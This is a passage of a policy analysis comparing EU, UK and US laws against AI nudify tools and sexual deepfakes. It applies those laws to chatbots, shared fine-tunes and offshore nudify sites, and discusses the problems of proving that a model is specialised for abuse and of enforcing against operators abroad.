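The nudify ban's start date is the hardest to establish. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Britain planned to have a ban by the end of the year, but there appears to have been no confirmation since that the offence is in force. Digital Watch reported that ministers were also preparing to extend online safety regulation to chatbots. They wanted internet providers to block sites that refused to comply and were beyond the Online Safety Act's reach. The chatbot change would address the gap Ofcom found with Grok's standalone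 app.

Ofcom's own rules mostly concern what happens after someone has made an image. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) followed on 16 November, with rules requiring sites and apps to take stronger measures against CSAM. Such rules can keep a picture from reaching other pupils at a school, but they don't affect a person who generates it on a home computer and keeps it there.

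Criminal offences also pose a risk to the young people they are partly meant to protect. YJLC points out that children may use nudify apps without understanding that the software or the result is illegal, and that some may have been groomed or coerced. It expects diversion, which keeps a child out of court, to be the right response in many cases.

### The American removal duty

The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated imagery. It does not cover making or possessing the images. It also applies to images of children, but only if the child is identifiable, so it does not cover images of invented children.

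Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way of handling requests. The person who posted the image still has the file, however, and an altered copy may not count as identical, so the victim might have to report that copy too. A bikini edit would probably not qualify for removal, because the Act concerns nudity and sexual conduct.

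The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can treat a platform's failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice. Its role in enforcing removal is similar to Ofcom's, but the Act gives it no power to order a company to make a safer image generator.

Indicator found ten nudify tools with a presence on mainstream platforms in the two weeks after the Act passed. Several could by then make a sexually posed image or a short video from one photograph. The findings show how much of the market federal legislators had left alone, but not that the Act failed, because it does not ban the tools and its removal duty had not yet begun.

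Minnesota went further with HF 1606, which bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, doing it for them, or advertising such a service. The ban applies regardless of the owner's purpose. It exempts services that require real skill from the user, such as a conventional photo editor in which the user would have to paint the result by hand.

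Texas and Tennessee chose narrower tests. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, so a developer could argue that its system has another use. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce a tool designed to create CSAM.

### How the laws apply to three products

| | Chatbot with weak filters | Fine-tune shared without charge | Nudify site based abroad |
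|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Covered if forbidden images are foreseeable and safeguards inadequate | Uncertain for a private sharer | Clearly covered; hard to enforce |
| England and Wales | Generator offences do not fit; Online Safety Act covers images shared on platforms | Covered if made for CSAM | Nudify offence fits, once in force; hard to enforce |
| Take It Down Act | Only after someone posts an image | Only after someone posts an image | Only after someone posts an image |
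| Minnesota | Probably covered | Uncertain | Covered; hard to enforce |

#### The chatbot

The EU ban is the only one of the major new laws written to address a chatbot that undresses people in photographs when users ask in ordinary language, even though the company did not design it for this and forbids it in its terms. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the ban can apply to everyday image generators if users can predictably get the forbidden content from them without real technical changes, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

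A test like the one Reuters ran on Grok would be useful evidence here. If 45 of 55 plain requests produced actual nudity, it would be hard to deny that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible. But Reuters counted sexualised images, so a regulator would have to show how many revealed intimate parts. Comparisons with competitors would help establish the state of the art. The ban also covers images that never leave the app, which is an advantage over both the Digital Services Act and Britain's current rules.

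British prosecutors would struggle to use either of the new generator offences, because the company did not build its chatbot for abuse. In Minnesota, the company's good intentions would not matter. But a court may have to decide whether a service that blocks most attempts and misses a few "allows" nudification.

#### The fine-tune

British law best covers the case where someone retrains an open model to produce images of a particular child and gives the file away on a forum. The maker, the distributor and everyone who knowingly keeps the file could be committing an offence, even though nobody paid for it. Police still have to find them, and the offence does not apply to the company that released the original model for general use.

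The EU ban fits less well. The AI Act regulates products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a product away doesn't exempt a company, but an anonymous hobbyist may not be engaged in commerce. A small add-on file may also not count as an "AI system" until someone combines it with a base model. Member states' criminal law would usually work better.

A base model developer's filter is unlikely to count as an adequate safeguard if any user can switch it off with a minor change to the code, because that is hardly a "significant technical modification". Retraining the model on abuse images seems much more likely to count as one. If the Commission's final guidelines confirm this, the developer would have to build in protection that withstands minor tampering, but would not be responsible for everything a determined offender did later.

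AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued for roughly this limit while the law was under negotiation. The group wanted to spare open-source providers who take reasonable precautions from liability for other people's misuse. The final text partly addresses this by making the corrections required of a provider depend in part on the system's release strategy. This concession is sensible because developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. However, it also means that the law requires least of developers after release, when open models are most often misused.

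AI Forensics found another weak point in the sites that host models, some of which let users run a model through a web page without downloading it. On one large host, only 3% of the audited pages moderated their output, The Next Web reported. The outlet concluded that a ban on apps leaves the underlying capability in place. That is true of downloadable files, but a web page that undresses people on request looks much like any other nudify service, and the EU ban may well cover anyone who offers one commercially.

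### Proving that a model is "specialised" for abuse

A law based on intention requires evidence of what the model's maker intended. Mai and colleagues describe investigators who seize a device holding an image generator but find no prompts or pictures. Normally they would judge intention from where the model had circulated, how its maker advertised it, and what the files were called. Intention should not be hard to prove if a model was shared on an abuse forum and named after a victim. Without such clues, investigators would have to infer it from the model itself, and when the paper appeared in November 2026, no prosecution in Britain or the United States had yet shown how to do that.

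One possible measure is propensity, or how readily a model produces abuse imagery compared with other content. Another is uplift, or how much easier the model makes it to produce that imagery than existing tools do. If an original model produced abuse imagery in 2 of 100 neutral attempts and a retrained version did so in 70, the retrained version would have a high propensity and a large uplift. If the original had already done so in 68, the retrained version would still have a high propensity but almost no uplift.

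The results could also mislead, because a model retrained on adult pornography might constantly produce sexual images without having anything to do with children. And an investigator would usually have to generate illegal images to get these results. Training software sometimes leaves traces that could help. One study found that sexually explicit add-ons were trained with different settings from other add-ons, though nobody has established that this difference is reliable enough for a court.

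Offenders can also split the capability between files. A general photo-editing model is lawful, and an add-on that reproduces one girl's face might look harmless, but together they can make a fake nude of her. Neither file is plainly an abuse generator, so prosecutors would have to show what the owner meant to do with the combination. The problem could be large, because one study that Mai and colleagues cite found about 35,000 add-ons on public sites that could generate non-consensual images of particular people.

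The EU and Minnesota avoid much of this difficulty for hosted services, because a regulator can submit a lawful test photograph and look at the result. Their approach depends less on the developer's state of mind, but it gives developers more reason to worry about misuse they never wanted. The stricter British test of intention seems justified for criminal penalties, but a test of what the product does is more practical for orders to add safeguards.

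#### The nudify site

A site that advertises undressing has an obvious purpose, and the EU ban applies to it wherever the operator is based, as long as the site serves the EU market. But the operator's location matters when authorities try to collect a fine. The only site in the Agora check that had disappeared was governed by the law of a member state. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) also identifies platforms hosted outside the EU as a challenge for authorities.

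By August, ISD had counted 181 nudify sites, of which 163 appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom. If a regulator took six months over each, as Ofcom did with Itai Tech, and handled ten at a time, it would need about eight years for the 163, and operators could open new ones in the meantime. Blocking orders and pressure on suppliers scale better. Losing card payments or disappearing from search results could hurt many sites at once, even when no one knows who owns them.

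British prosecutors may also have to choose between offences. A site built to undress adults in photographs does not obviously have the purpose of producing CSAM, even if it accepts children's photographs. The offence for nudify tools would fit more easily, but its uncertain start date leaves a gap. In the United States, the Take It Down Act would help a victim only after someone had posted the image on a covered platform. Minnesota could sue the operator, but an operator abroad could ignore the court, as San Francisco's foreign defendants could.

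### New laws or better use of the old ones?

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, argues that legislators rushed the EU ban and used the wrong process, though critics of the ban do not dispute the harm. The AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. Parliament instead added the ban in March 2026 to a bill meant to simplify the Act, and both institutions had approved the text by the end of June. The same bill postponed other protections. Haste may explain some of the problems with the wording, such as the difference between "reliably prevent" and "sufficiently reduce".

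Others think Europe already had the power to act against Grok. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said that regulators could already order X to change the feature or switch it off. X also had to assess the risks of new features before launch, and the Digital Services Act required platforms of every size to remove illegal content once they knew of it. On this view, the Commission needed to use existing law. Almost a year later, it still had not ruled on Grok.

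The case for new rules is that earlier EU laws do not stop a company from selling a tool that makes fake nudes in private. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe the Digital Services Act as a key tool, but only for images that people share on online platforms. An EU directive on violence against women, which takes effect in 2027, will require all member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes, but only when someone makes them accessible to the public. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews that legislators had seen a gap in the law and used the bill to close it.

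Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped design the ban, told Entrevue he thought the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He preferred banning the technology to reprimanding platforms. But a new law can supply only the tools, not the determination. The Commission's AI Office will be in charge of the largest cases, so any lack of determination under the Digital Services Act could easily carry over.

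Both sides are partly right, because they have different products in mind. For Grok's public edits on X, existing law was probably strong enough, and the main failing was delay. For nudify sites and images made privately in an app, the old European rules left a gap. Australia's experience suggests that enforcement can matter more than new rules, since its regulator used existing standards to get the most-used nudify services to withdraw or change. But it had to act against one provider at a time, and some services later returned. The EU ban would at least make the lack of a safeguard against fake nudes a violation in itself.

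Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies to think more about protection. The second effect seems more likely in the near term, because large companies have assets in Europe and 7% of their turnover is a lot of money. The operators of the nine sites have much less to lose, and the authorities will probably have to reach them through the companies that handle their payments, logins and traffic.
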